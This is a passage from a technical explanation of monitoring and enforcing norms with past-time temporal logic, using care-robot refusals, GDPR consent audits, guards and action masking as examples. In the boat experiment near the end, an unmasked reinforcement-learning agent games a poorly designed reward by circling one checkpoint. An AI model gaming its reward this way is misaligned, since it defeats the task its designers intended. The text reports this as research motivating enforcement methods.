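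A companion system stores history in the list of norms itself. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), a user can add a prohibition by telling the agent "you mustn't" do something, and remove it with "you may". A resident's refusal could likewise add G ¬ask to the list, and an invitation could delete it. For a single camera, this would work without any past operator. But the general norm that refusals create bans and invitations lift them would exist only in the dialogue program, where nobody could check it together with the robot's other norms.

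A condition that looks back would also improve the robot's explanations. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) presents a method for answering "why" questions about agents with several temporal objectives. Its shopping robot answers them by comparing what it did with an alternative run. If the resident asked their robot after step 4 why it had not mentioned the camera again, it could reply that doing so would have broken a more important rule. The resident might then ask why that rule applied. The formula (¬invite) S refuse helps answer this, since it is true at step 4 only because of the refusal at step 3.

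## How a robot evaluates a past-time formula, and the memory it needs

The robot evaluates (¬invite) S refuse by updating a one-bit flag at every step instead of searching its trace. A general form of this method works for every past-time formula.

### Looking one step back

Each past operator has a rule that computes its present value from the present step and the one before:

| Formula | True now if | Stored value before step 0 |
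|---|---|---|
| Y a | a was true at the previous step | false |
| O a | a is true now, or O a was true at the previous step | false |
| H a | a is true now, and H a was true at the previous step | true |
| a S b | b is true now, or a is true now and a S b was true at the previous step | false |

The rule for "since" splits the definition of a S b into two cases, according to when b was true. If b is true now, a S b is true now. If b was true only at an earlier step, a S b is true now if and only if a is true now and a S b was true one step ago.

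Havelund and Roşu used these rules to test software at NASA, as described in their 2002 paper *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*. *Pure-Past Action Masking*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, states the principle behind the rules, which is that a formula's current value depends only on the present events and the previous values of its parts.

The values before step 0 are a convention, and Havelund and Roşu chose a different one for Y. They let Y a equal a at the first step, as if the state at that step had always held, because an engineer may start monitoring a program that is already running. This is a sensible guess for a lasting fact such as "the gate is up", but a poor one for events. If the robot's first step contained both a request and the resident's refusal, the refusal would count as having come before the request, and the robot's first request would be a breach.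 Roşu's later paper, *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, starts every stored value at false, which gives the results used here.

Havelund and Roşu also added an operator that suits refusals. The interval [refuse, invite) is true if the resident has refused at some step and has not invited at that step or later. Its rule is that invite is false now, and either refuse is true now or the interval was true one step ago. On the ten-step trace it agrees with (¬invite) S refuse. The two differ only if one step lists both a refusal and an invitation, which makes the interval false and the "since" formula true at that step. A care worker may find "from refusal to invitation" easier to check than a formula with a negation on the left of a "since".

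### The monitor as a program

A monitor is a program that reads the trace step by step and keeps the truth value of a formula up to date. Roşu's method produces one from any past-time formula:

1. List the parts of the formula that begin with a temporal operator, inner ones before outer ones. Give each part one stored bit, and set it to false. (Rewrite H a as ¬O ¬a first, so that false is the right starting value.)
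2. When a new step arrives, go through the list in order. For O and S, compute the new value with the rules above. For Y a, use the stored bit as the present value, and save the present value of a for the next step.
3. Combine the results into the value of the whole formula, and report a breach if it is false.
4. Replace the old bits with the new ones and wait for the next step.

For the refusal norm, G(ask → ¬Y((¬invite) S refuse)), the monitor evaluates the part inside the G. The method gives one bit to the "since" and one to the Y. These two bits are always equal after a step, so a single bit, called "stands" here, is enough. The program then has two lines, with := for "becomes":

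- breach := ask ∧ stands
- stands := refuse ∨ (¬invite ∧ stands)

The first line has to read the bit before the second line updates it, because Y refers to the value at the previous step. Swapping the lines has the same effect as leaving Y out of the formula.

The open promise, (¬deliver ∧ ¬release) S promise, needs one more bit:

- open := promise ∨ (¬deliver ∧ ¬release ∧ open)

The table shows both bits after each step of the trace.

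| Step | Event | open | stands | Check on asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | promise | 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | ask | 1 | 0 | old "stands" is 0: no breach |
| 3 | refuse | 1 | 1 | |
| 4 | – | 1 | 1 | |
| 5 | deliver | 0 | 1 | |
| 6 | invite | 0 | 0 | |
| 7 | ask | 0 | 0 | old "stands" is 0: no breach |
| 8 | refuse | 0 | 1 | |
| 9 | promise | 1 | 1 | |

If the robot had asked at step 4, the old value of "stands" would have been 1 and the monitor would have reported a breach. The request would not have changed "stands", so a second request at step 5 would have been a breach too.

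A designer can test such a small program completely. The two lines for the refusal norm depend on one bit and three events, so there are only 16 cases to compare with the definition. This is worth doing even when software writes the monitor. Havelund and Roşu print an example in which a program shortened the monitor's code by rearranging its conditions. One of the shortened lines depends on four yes/no values, and for one of their 16 combinations it counts an interval as open when it should be closed.

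### Two bits or a year of records

Havelund and Roşu's first version stored the present and previous values of every part of the formula, including event names and parts joined by "and" or "or". They then noticed that only the temporal operators need values from the previous step. A formula with k temporal operators therefore needs k bits carried from one step to the next, plus some working space. Processing a step takes time proportional to the length of the formula. Neither the memory nor the time per step depends on the length of the trace.

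A robot could instead keep the whole log and search it when a question comes up. At ten entries a second, the log grows by about 315 million entries a year. A modern robot can store that many, but searching them may be slow. A plain search has to go through the entire log to establish that a resident has never refused the camera, while the monitor reads one bit and does the same amount of work in its tenth year as on its first day. A home robot that keeps only the monitor's two bits also avoids storing a detailed record of somebody's private life.

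The log does have advantages over the bit. Suppose the care home decides in June that a doctor's order also lifts a refusal. The bit "stands" was computed under the old rule and doesn't show whether a doctor gave such an order in March. With the log, the robot can run the new monitor over the old entries once and continue from there. The bit also contains no date, so a refusal that lapses after a month needs a timestamp. And if the robot fails to notice an invitation, the bit stays wrong until another one comes.

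### Few bits, many states

A monitor's stored bits represent the state of an automaton, and n bits can distinguish up to 2ⁿ states. A robot with twenty unrelated "since" conditions needs only twenty bits, although a diagram of the corresponding automaton would have 1,048,576 states.

De Giacomo and colleagues showed that the automaton for a past-time formula can be exponentially large. The monitor stays small because it never builds this automaton. It stores only the current state, in binary, and computes the next one when a step arrives. A planner that must consider every possible future may still have to handle all the states, though *A General Automata Model for First-Order Temporal Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) points out that symbolic techniques can represent these automata efficiently.

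Some combinations of bits often cannot occur. For example, O refuse is true whenever (¬invite) S refuse is true, so the bits for these two formulas have only three possible combinations. The refusal norm's automaton also has three states, but for a different reason. It needs a second bit to record a breach, and after a breach the verdict no longer depends on whether a refusal stands, so two of the four combinations merge into one state.

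Research on norms for groups of agents also finds very large numbers of states. In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) compare static systems of norms, in which the forbidden actions depend only on the present situation, with dynamic ones, in which they also depend on the current normative state. A fixed rule updates that state as the situation changes.

Their simplest example has one producer, who can serve one customer at a time, and two customers who keep asking for the same goods. A static system can forbid serving the first customer, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. The first two options leave one customer without goods forever, and the third allows this. A dynamic system can make the producer take turns. The same problem arises if two residents, Ana and Ben, both want to walk with the robot every afternoon. The robot can solve it with one bit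 of memory, or with a past-time formula under which it is Ben's turn if (¬walkBen) S walkAna is true.

With several producers, each has its own turn counter. Ten producers with eight customers have 8¹⁰ normative states, more than a billion, but ten counters of three bits each take only 30 bits. Huang and colleagues report that in the worst case, a dynamic system needs exponentially many normative states to achieve a goal written in computation tree logic. Finding suitable norms can also take exponential time, but following them need not take exponential memory. In the construction they use to show how hard it is to find such norms, the norms have to keep track of what is written on a tape of limited length. A tape of 100 cells with two possible symbols per cell has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents, and a program can store any of them in 100 bits.

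### Why fewer bits would not be enough

A monitor's memory must differ after two histories if the same later events could require different verdicts. The monitor's later verdicts depend only on its memory and those events, so if its memory were the same after both histories, it would give the same verdicts and at least one would be wrong.

The monitor needs at least one bit of memory for the refusal norm. If the robot asks immediately after steps 0 to 3 of the trace, it commits a breach, but it would not if nothing had happened at step 3. The monitor must therefore distinguish these two histories, which requires two memory states. The histories that end at step 2 and step 6 can share a state because no refusal stands after either, so the same later events would lead to the same breaches.

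This is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which gives the size of the smallest automaton for a language. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) uses the same idea to design software that supervises teams of AI agents. In this design, the software should keep only the parts of the past that change which future actions are valid.

Roşu uses this argument to show that one bit per temporal operator is generally close to the minimum memory needed. Suppose the resident can separately refuse ten kinds of request, such as the camera, the microphone or a reminder to exercise. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of standing refusals. Any two patterns differ on at least one kind of request, and if the robot makes that request next, it commits a breach under one pattern but not the other. A monitor therefore needs a different memory state for each pattern, which takes at least ten bits.

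Past-time formulas need only modest memory, but other ways of writing norms can require far more. Monitoring a future-only formula can take memory exponential in its length. Roşu proves that for some regular expressions (a common notation for patterns in sequences) that include "not", the memory grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) in the length of the expression. There are even prohibitions that no program can monitor. An artificial example is "knock n times in a row only if n belongs to this set", where no program can decide which numbers belong to the set.

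### Every second visit

Past operators cannot express some norms that need very little memory. Suppose the robot should offer to water the plants on every second visit to a resident's room, starting with the first. The robot can track this with a single bit that flips at each visit, but no past-time formula means "the number of visits so far is odd".

To see why, consider a trace with a visit at every step and no other events. Event names have the same truth value at every step, and so do combinations of them with "and", "or" and "not". Once a and b stop changing, a S b does too, because it is true if b is true, false if both are false, and equal to its previous value if only a is true. The same goes for O and H, which are abbreviations that use S. Only Y introduces a delay, and it is one step long. A formula with k occurrences of Y therefore cannot change its value after step k, but whether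 the number of visits is odd changes at every step.

De Giacomo and colleagues explain that past-time formulas can express exactly the same properties of finite traces as star-free regular expressions. These expressions can use "not" but can't use the star, the symbol for repeating a pattern any number of times. They also study a richer logic that allows full regular expressions about the past. This logic can express parity and everything else that a finite automaton can recognise, and its automata are still at most exponential in the size of the formula. However, people who are not programmers will probably find its notation harder to read.

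A designer who wants to keep the simpler logic can add a flag called "odd" and define it by its own previous value. The flag is true if there is a visit now and it was false one step ago, or if there is no visit now and it was true one step ago. Flags defined this way can express more than past operators alone, whereas the flag for a standing refusal only named something a formula could already express.

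The robot's own actions offer another way out, because they mark every second visit:

G(visit → (offer ↔ ¬Y((¬visit) S (visit ∧ offer))))

The robot must make an offer on a visit exactly when it did not make one on the previous visit. This differs from counting if the robot makes a mistake. If it forgets the offer on the third visit, the formula requires one on the fourth, while the counting rule does not require one until the fifth. The formula may well be the better norm for watering plants.

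### Three refusals, and rates

Counting up to a fixed number is possible. "The resident has refused at least three times" is:

O(refuse ∧ Y O(refuse ∧ Y O refuse))

The innermost part finds a first refusal, and each Y requires the next refusal to come at a later step. The formula is false throughout the ten-step trace, which has only two refusals. The version for two refusals, O(refuse ∧ Y O refuse), is true at steps 8 and 9.

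A care home might prefer to count only refusals with no invitation between them. For two refusals, the formula is (¬invite) S (refuse ∧ Y((¬invite) S refuse)). It is false at step 8 because the invitation at step 6 lifted the first refusal. This count restarts after each invitation, so the robot could use it to notice that it keeps asking when it shouldn't.

Counting by nesting operators wastes memory, however. Roşu's method uses five bits for the formula for three refusals, one for each temporal operator, although a counter from 0 to 3 needs only two. The difference grows with the number being counted. In one of Heng's experiments, a team of AI agents was allowed 20 command runs in total. A nested formula that detects the 21st run has 21 "once" operators and 20 Ys, so it needs 41 bits, whereas a counter needs five. Forty-one bits is still a trivial amount of memory, but the formula would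 be hard to read.

Limits on rates are harder still to express. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, point out that past-time logic cannot directly express a limit on a rate over a moving window, because it has no arithmetic. For a short window, a designer can list the cases. "The robot has asked at least three times in the last ten steps" is true if at least one of the 120 possible sets of three steps contains a request at each step. Listing cases is impractical for a rule that the resident should not have to refuse more than a fifth of the robot's requests in any hour. At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps. The robot could record requests and refusals with two bits per step, in about nine kilobytes, but a formula that listed every acceptable combination would be too long to be practical. Kekatos and colleagues suggest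 using a logic that can add up values, or a language for computing with streams of numbers.

Without a window, even a finite automaton can't evaluate the condition "the resident has refused more often than they have issued invitations". The monitor must store something different after five refusals than after six, because five invitations would then make the condition false in the first case and leave it true in the second. The same holds for any two different numbers of refusals, so no fixed number of bits is enough for every possible trace. In practice, a 64-bit counter would never overflow in a resident's lifetime, and the designer can define a flag that compares the two counts and use it in the formula.

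## Memory for many people, many promises and time limits

One bit is enough to record a standing refusal only if there is one resident and one kind of request. On a ward, Ana's refusal of the camera should not stop the robot from asking Ben about it, or from asking Ana whether she wants a reminder to exercise. The robot needs a separate bit for each resident and kind of request, or 200 bits for 40 residents and five kinds of request.

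A designer could get these bits with the operators introduced so far by copying the refusal norm 200 times, with event names such as refuseAnaCamera. But the designer would have to add to the list whenever a new resident moved in or a new promise was made. Each promise that may still be open takes one more bit, and the number of promises has no upper limit, so the memory needed is also unlimited.

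### Formulas with people and dates

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can refer to individual people and to lengths of time. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) defines a version in which events have arguments, so refuse(Ana, camera) and refuse(Ben, camera) are different events. Formulas can contain variables and the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). Each step has a time stamp, and each temporal operator can have a time interval. With times in days, a S[c,d] b is true at a step if b was true at some step between c and d days ago and a has been true at every step after that one.

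Suppose the robot must not ask person x about subject y if x refused y within the last 30 days and has not reopened the matter. The norm is:

G ∀x ∀y (ask(x, y) → ¬((¬invite(x, y)) S[0,30] refuse(x, y)))

The earlier refusal norm had a Y in front of the "since". Here, a Y would make the formula count the 30 days back from the previous step instead of from the request. Suppose Ana refuses the camera on day 0 and the robot asks her again on day 35, with the step just before that request on day 29. The refusal is 35 days old, but with the Y the formula would measure its age as 29 days and report a breach. Leaving out the Y is safe if each step has only one event, because a request and a refusal then never share a step.

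The formula (¬deliver(p) ∧ ¬release(p)) S promise(x, p) is true for each open promise p to person x. Delivering a newspaper therefore no longer closes a promise to bring tea, as long as the robot logs each delivery and release with the identifier of the right promise.

### How many dates to keep

For the 30-day norm, the robot needs only the date of the latest refusal for each person and subject. Suppose Ana refused the camera on days 3 and 10. Any invitation that lifts the second refusal also lifts the first, and the first expires a week earlier. From day 10 on, the first refusal therefore never makes a difference, and the robot can overwrite its date. The monitor can keep a table with one row per standing refusal and update it at each step:

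1. If x reopens subject y, delete the row for x and y.
2. Delete every row whose date is more than 30 days ago.
3. If x refuses y, write the present date in the row for x and y, replacing any earlier date.

The robot may ask x about y if the table has no row for them.

If the norm instead concerns refusals from at least seven days ago, with no upper limit, the monitor needs the earliest refusal since the last invitation. Basin and colleagues store the age of each entry. Here the age can stop increasing at seven days, because any greater age also meets the time limit.

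If an interval has both a lower and an upper limit, the monitor can need to store several dates. For example, a nurse might follow up if a resident refused therapy between 7 and 30 days ago and has not reopened the matter. Suppose the resident refused on days 0, 26 and 28. The formula is true from day 7 to day 30 because of the first refusal, false on days 31 and 32, and true again from day 33 to day 58. On day 28, the monitor still needs all three dates. Without the first, the formula would be false on days 28 to 30. Without the second, it would become true again only on day 35, and without the third, it would become false after day 56.

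Three dates per person and subject are always enough for this interval. Each refusal makes the formula true for a period of 24 consecutive days, so refusals up to 24 days apart leave no gap between their periods. Within the last 30 days, at most one pair of consecutive refusals can be further apart than that, and the monitor needs only the dates that determine where the periods on either side of the gap begin and end. A narrower interval leaves more gaps, and for "exactly 30 days ago" the monitor needs every date.

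The table gives the totals for the ward's 200 combinations of resident and request, with eight bytes per date.

| When the refusal must have happened | Stored for each resident and request | Total for the ward |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | One bit | 25 bytes |
| Within the last 30 days | The latest date | 1.6 kB |
| At least 7 days ago | The earliest date since the last invitation | 1.6 kB |
| Between 7 and 30 days ago | Up to 3 dates | 4.8 kB |
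| Exactly 30 days ago | Up to 31 dates | 49.6 kB |

Even the largest total is smaller than a typical photograph. A monitor that doesn't remove redundant dates would need up to 49.6 kB for the interval from 7 to 30 days as well.

### Chomicki's tables and MonPoly

The idea of replacing a history with tables comes from database research. Toman's *Logical Data Expiration* gives the example of a company that must not rehire anyone it has fired. A list of current employees is not enough to check this rule, but storing every past version of the database would be wasteful.

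*Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding* (Chomicki, 1995) solves this by adding an auxiliary table to the current database state for each part of the formula that begins with a temporal operator. For the hiring rule, a single table lists everyone the company has ever fired. When the database changes, the program computes the new tables from the old ones and the new state, applying the one-bit update rule to whole tables. It can then discard the old state.

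The encoding is "bounded" because the size of the tables depends on how many different values have appeared in the data, not on how many steps have passed. Even after ten years, a table of residents and subjects has at most one row for each resident-subject pair.

This is less reassuring for promises, because each promise brings a new identifier. The table of open promises stays short if the robot keeps its promises, since each delivery removes a row. But a table of all the promises it has kept gains a row with each delivery and never loses one.

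Basin and colleagues extended Chomicki's method to formulas that also contain future operators with a deadline. Their algorithm is the basis of MonPoly, a program that reads a formula and a time-stamped log and lists the entries that violate the formula. MonPoly can process events as they occur or check a stored log afterwards, as Basin, Krstić and colleagues explain in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*. If a norm requires delivery within five days, MonPoly may have to wait five days before it can determine whether a promise was kept. Basin and colleagues prove that the amount of stored data is at most polynomial in the number of different values if the number of steps that can share a time stamp is limited. Without that limit, a waiting monitor could accumulate any number of undecided steps with the same time stamp.

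Negation can make a table infinite. Suppose the robot should alert a nurse if a resident in the garden was without an alarm pendant at some time in the last week:

garden(x) ∧ O[0,7] ¬pendant(x)

The second part is true of every possible x that has no pendant, including people who have never been near the ward. Basin and colleagues rewrite such formulas so that each part is true of only finitely many values. Here, the second part becomes O[0,7](¬pendant(x) ∧ F[0,7] garden(x)), which is true only of people who are in the garden within a week of being without a pendant. But the new "eventually" refers to the future, so their algorithm may delay the alert by a week. A better second part is O[0,7](resident(x) ∧ ¬pendant(x)), where resident(x) is true of everyone who lives on the ward.

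### Tables or a search of the log

For some formulas, the monitor cannot keep such a table. A logged refusal includes both the resident and the subject, so the monitor can add a row immediately. But suppose the robot must not introduce itself to anyone whose voice it has recorded before, and its software can only compare two given voices. It cannot list in advance all the voices that would match a recording, so the robot has to keep the recordings and search them for a match when a later visitor speaks.

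*Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) presents a check that finds these cases before monitoring starts. For each event, the designer specifies which arguments the log supplies and which must already be known. The check then determines whether the known values would be available in time. For a S b, the monitor can build a table if b supplies its values without relying on later events and a either needs only those values or supplies its own. The monitor uses tables for these parts of the formula and searches the log for the rest, keeping only the log entries those searches need.

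The researchers tested the program on selected clauses of two US privacy laws. It could use tables for seven of the eight past-time parts of the health policy (HIPAA), but only four of the nine in the financial policy (GLBA). These proportions are weak evidence about privacy law in general, because the researchers made sure that both policies contained parts suitable for tables. Compared with searching the log for everything, the program was 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast on the health policy and 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast on the financial one.

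With no time limit on the past operators, the tables took up 2.2 GB after 13,000 steps, or about 170 kB per step. The traces were randomly generated, and a ward's log would probably repeat the same names and subjects much more often. Still, a designer should estimate how many different values a norm will have to handle before assuming that its tables will be small.

### Consent that someone can withdraw

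The best-developed application to a norm of this kind is consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which came into force in May 2018. Article 7(3) gives people the right to withdraw consent at any time. Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019), in *Monitoring the GDPR?*, express the resulting limit on the use of data as follows, in the present notation:

use(d, i, x) → (O ground(x, d)) ∨ ((¬revoke(x, d)) S consent(x, d))

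Here x is a person, d is a class of data, such as camera footage, and i is an item, such as one recording. An organisation may use the item if it has claimed another legal ground, such as a contract, or if the person has consented and not withdrawn consent since. The "since" part has the same structure as a standing refusal, but it permits an action instead of forbidding one. If the log is empty, the robot may ask about the camera but may not use any footage.

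Arfelt and colleagues applied their formulas to a log from a foundation that gives grants to lawyers and architects. The log contained 12,151 events from 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. None of the entries was labelled "consent" or "use", so the researchers had to translate them. For example, they counted the receipt of an application as consent, because applicants had to tick a consent box before they could submit the form. MonPoly then processed the log almost instantly and found 17 violations:

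- In seven cases, applicants submitted an account number before the foundation had approved the application and had a reason to hold it.
- In one case, the foundation paid out money without a recorded approval.
- In eight cases, applicants withdrew their applications but the foundation never deleted the data.
- In one case, the log recorded a payment after the foundation had closed the application and deleted its data.

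The foundation did not have to comply with the GDPR at the time. The audit is good evidence that MonPoly can find real breaches in an ordinary business log, but it did not test withdrawn consent. No log entry counted as "revoke", so the formula would have given the same results with "once" in place of "since".

Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2023), in *Enforcing the GDPR*, built a system that prevents breaches while an application runs. They also corrected two of the earlier formulas. The formula for consent did not check who the data came from, so one person's consent could justify the use of another's data. On the ward, Ana's consent could have covered footage of Ben. The formula for the right to object to an organisation's legal ground allowed the use of data if nobody had objected since the organisation last claimed a ground, so the organisation could override an objection by repeating its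 claim. The corrected formula uses "once", which makes an objection permanent for that item of data, even if the person later changes their mind.

The system gives each input its own identifier and attaches that identifier to everything computed from the input. On a robot, Ana's withdrawal of consent would then also cover a written summary of her footage. Hublet and colleagues tested the system with a microblog, a conference manager and a health record manager. Ordinary requests took less than 75 milliseconds, which was up to ten times as long as without enforcement. Most of that time was spent waiting for the monitor's decision. Such a delay would hardly matter before a robot speaks or switches on a camera, but it might matter in a fast control loop.

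*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) presents EnfGuard, a faster tool that can issue commands at any time, not only in response to an action. This is useful for a duty to delete footage by a certain date, because the deadline may arrive when nothing else is happening. EnfGuard also supports named definitions within a formula, so several norms could share one definition of a standing refusal.

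Much larger logs can be checked if the answer isn't needed immediately. *Scalable Offline Monitoring* describes a 2014 case study with several billion log entries (0.4 TB) from two years of computer use. Checking them against policies on system updates and access to sensitive resources took a few hours on 1,000 machines. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, cite another study that checked several million entries against formulas with over 1,000 operators, but they knew of no study on that scale that used legal rules. A ward robot that logs a few hundred promises, requests and refusals a day would produce a much smaller log than those in either study.

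### When a record can go

Toman describes two ways to decide what to delete. A policy can set a fixed period for keeping data, such as five years for tax forms, or the program can delete whatever could not affect the answer to any permitted question, however the history continues. Toman notes that no method can always keep the least possible data, so the realistic aim is a limit on stored data that does not grow with the length of the history.

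Under the 30-day norm, the robot can delete a refusal when it expires, when a newer one replaces it, or when the resident reopens the matter. If refusals never expire and the monitor stores only whether one stands, it must keep that record until an invitation arrives. A resident who moves away will never issue one, so the designer may want to let departure end the refusal too:

(¬invite(x, y) ∧ ¬leave(x)) S refuse(x, y)

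As with a single bit, deletion is safe only for the norms the robot has when it deletes. If the care home extends the period from 30 to 60 days, the robot may wrongly repeat some requests during the first 30 days after the change, because it has already deleted the older refusals.

A richer language for norms can also make deletion much harder. Toman considers a logic with variables for moments in time, which can express that exactly the same people were present on two occasions. To recognise a repetition, the robot may have to store every distinct group it has seen. Forty residents can form more than a trillion groups, although a robot that checks once a day would see at most 365 of them in a year.

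A resident who says "do not ask me again, and delete everything you have about me" makes two requests that the robot cannot fully satisfy together. If it deleted everything, its memory would be the same as if the resident had never refused, and nothing would stop it from asking again. To honour the first request, it must keep some trace of the refusal and a way to recognise the resident. It can delete the resident's words, the recording and, if the refusal never expires, the date.

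The rule that nobody may use deleted data raises the same problem. Arfelt and colleagues write it as use(d, i, x) → ¬O delete(d, i, x). The monitor has to keep the identifier of every deleted item, even after the content is gone. That is how MonPoly could detect the late payment in the foundation's log.

The designer can avoid the conflict by choosing a different default. If the robot may bring up the camera only with residents who have invited it to, deleting a resident's records makes it stay silent on the subject. Under this rule, the robot can never bring up the subject first. That may be acceptable for the camera, but it would be a poor rule for offering help to someone who seems unwell.

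### An operator that forgets the past

Sometimes a norm should ignore earlier events even if the robot still has a record of them. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen proposed an operator for this, written N and read "from now on". N a is true at a step if a would be true there with all earlier steps removed from the trace.

Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002), in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, illustrate it with an alarm that has a reset button. The formula G(alarm → O problem) requires a problem at or before every alarm. After a reset, only new problems should count:

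G(reset → N G(alarm → O problem))

Without the N, a problem from before the reset could still justify the alarm. A care home could use the same pattern to require fresh consent after each update to the camera's software:

G(update → N G(film → ((¬revoke) S consent)))

The pattern doesn't work for clearing old refusals. Suppose there are updates at steps 0 and 4, the resident refuses the camera at step 2, and the robot asks again at step 5. If the refusal norm replaced the consent norm in the formula, the second update would start a new history with no refusal in it. But the norm that started at step 0 would still apply, and its history includes the refusal, so the request would be a breach. Forgetting earlier events makes the consent norm stricter by removing old permissions, but it makes the refusal norm more lenient, and a more lenient norm cannot cancel a stricter one already in force.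 The designer should instead make an update one of the events that end a refusal, by writing a standing refusal as (¬invite ∧ ¬update) S refuse.

Any formula with N has an equivalent future-only formula at the first step of a run, but N can make formulas exponentially shorter than past and future operators alone can. N also increases the memory needed to decide whether a formula can be true at all. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete with N, which means that it can take exponential memory in the worst case, while polynomial memory is enough without N.

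Although N discards the past, it can increase the memory a monitor needs. For the equal-treatment norm at the entrance, with ten yes/no features, the robot needs only eleven bits, ten for the first visitor's features and one for whether it admitted that visitor. If the designer puts G N in front of the norm, each visitor in turn counts as the first, and the robot may have to remember how it treated every kind of visitor.

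## Making the robot act on the formula

A monitor can detect that the robot asked about the camera while the resident's refusal was still in force, but by then the resident has already heard the question. To prevent the breach, the robot has to use the formula before it chooses its next action.

### Moves that leave a way to comply

Alechina and colleagues enforce norms with a guard, a function that takes the history so far and returns the permitted next moves. A guard enforces a norm if every run it allows complies with the norm and the system always has a permitted move. The enforcement is perfect if the guard also allows every compliant run, so that it never interferes unnecessarily.

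Every norm φ has a canonical guard, written P(Y⊥ ∧ φ), where P is "once" and ⊥ is a formula that is always false. Y⊥ is meant to pick out the first step, but it does so only with the weak Y. With the strong Y that the paper defines, the whole formula would be false everywhere, so the designer should use the weak Y or replace Y⊥ with ¬Y true. The formula then goes back to the first step and checks the norm from there.

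Since φ may contain future operators, its truth at step 0 can depend on steps that have not happened yet. The guard permits a move if at least one possible continuation after it makes φ true at step 0. For example, after step 3 of the ten-step trace, asking at step 4 would breach the refusal norm whatever happened later, so the guard excludes it. The guard permits silence because the robot can still comply, for instance by never asking again.

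We can also use the canonical guard to test whether a norm can be enforced perfectly, because if it fails, every other guard will too. When it succeeds, no other guard that enforces the norm leaves the robot more freedom.

### How far ahead to look

To find out whether a compliant continuation exists, the guard has to search a model of the system. For a norm of the form G p and a model with n states, it never has to search more than n steps ahead, because a path of n steps must visit some state twice. If p stays true along the path, the system could repeat the loop between those two visits forever and keep p true. Alechina and colleagues show that a large enough lookahead exists for every safety norm they consider, and that the canonical guard with that lookahead enforces the norm perfectly.

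A lookahead that is too short can leave the system with no permitted move, which can be worse than a late warning. In their system with two branches, the wrong choice at step 1 leads to a violation at step 3. A guard that looks three steps ahead avoids the bad branch, but one that looks two steps ahead detects the violation only after the system has entered that branch and has no permitted move left.

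A designer can do most of this work in advance. For norms of the form "always ψ", where ψ concerns only the present and a fixed number of next steps, a program can list every state from which a violation is inevitable. This takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. While the robot runs, the guard only has to check whether the next state is on the list. Looking one step ahead is also enough if the system complies now and can always stay as it is. The refusal norm meets this condition because a robot that says nothing never repeats a request.

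Guards cannot always perfectly enforce duties without a deadline. In the two-state system from the same paper, where the norm is F p, the canonical guard always permits one more step of waiting because the system could still move to the state where p is true. It therefore permits the run that waits forever, and so no guard can enforce this norm perfectly. A guard can enforce it imperfectly by requiring the move at once, but this also rules out harmless delays. For example, a robot that had promised tea would have to set off for the kitchen immediately.

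Alechina and colleagues state that the canonical guard can enforce such duties imperfectly with a limited lookahead. For F p, they show that the number of states is an upper bound on the lookahead needed. The lookahead must be exactly right, because the window moves forward with the system. With a lookahead of one step, the guard in the two-state system requires the move immediately. With a lookahead of two, the upper bound here, p is still within reach after another step of waiting. The same is true at every later step, so the robot can keep postponing the move. Only a deadline can stop this, because it stays fixed while the robot moves towards it.

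### One formula for each action

Varricchione and colleagues' method, pure-past action masking, needs no lookahead. The designer writes one past-time formula for each action, and the agent can choose an action only when its formula is true of the history so far. They developed the method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The mask applies during and after learning, so the agent never tries a forbidden action. They also prove that the agent can still learn the best policy among those that comply with the formulas.

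In their main experiment, a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid serves drinks and snacks to four guests at a party. It earns a reward for each delivery. It knows where the guests are, but it cannot tell children from adults and has no memory of whom it has served, so without help it would keep serving whoever is nearest. The mask has its own inputs and its own memory. The action "serve" is available if this formula is true for some guest g:

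at(g) ∧ ((holdingFood ∧ ¬O servedFood(g)) ∨ (holdingDrink ∧ ¬O servedDrink(g) ∧ (¬minor(g) ∨ ¬holdingAlcohol)))

Each guest can therefore get at most one snack and one drink, and no child gets alcohol. The paper describes servedFood(g) as true if the guest has had food "previously". If so, servedFood(g) already records past servings, and the O in front of it adds nothing. O is needed only if servedFood(g) is true only at the moment of serving.

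The comparison agent used a restraining bolt, an add-on that gives extra rewards for following the rules but does not block any action. Each agent went through ten runs of 4,000 iterations, with up to 1,000 steps per iteration. The comparison agent broke the rules a median of 164.5 times, or about once in 24 iterations if the count is per run. The masked agent was designed so that it could not break them. It also learned to complete all four deliveries sooner and earned a higher median reward, probably because it had fewer actions to try.

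The second experiment shows how a mask can correct a badly chosen reward. A boat should complete clockwise laps of a small track with four checkpoints. It loses one point per step and gains three whenever it reaches a checkpoint from the correct side, so it can collect points by moving back and forth over a single checkpoint. The mask permits a move to the west only if this formula is true:

(¬(north ∨ west)) S (south ∨ east)

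This means the last checkpoint the boat reached was the southern or the eastern one. The other three moves have similar formulas. After training, the masked boat completed its laps and scored 100, the best possible performance. The unmasked boat scored 0 because it made as many anticlockwise moves as clockwise ones.

As printed, all four formulas are false until the boat has reached a checkpoint, so a boat that starts anywhere else could not move. A weak "since" would let it move. This mistake is easy to make with "since", and in a mask it stops the agent from acting rather than just producing a wrong report.

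### Masks compared with shields

The main alternative is a shield, a program that also returns the permitted actions at each step. The designer writes a future-only formula about the behaviour of the whole system and supplies a simplified model of the environment. A second program turns the formula into an automaton, combines it with the model and treats the result as a game. The shield permits only actions after which the agent can still comply with the formula, whatever the environment does.

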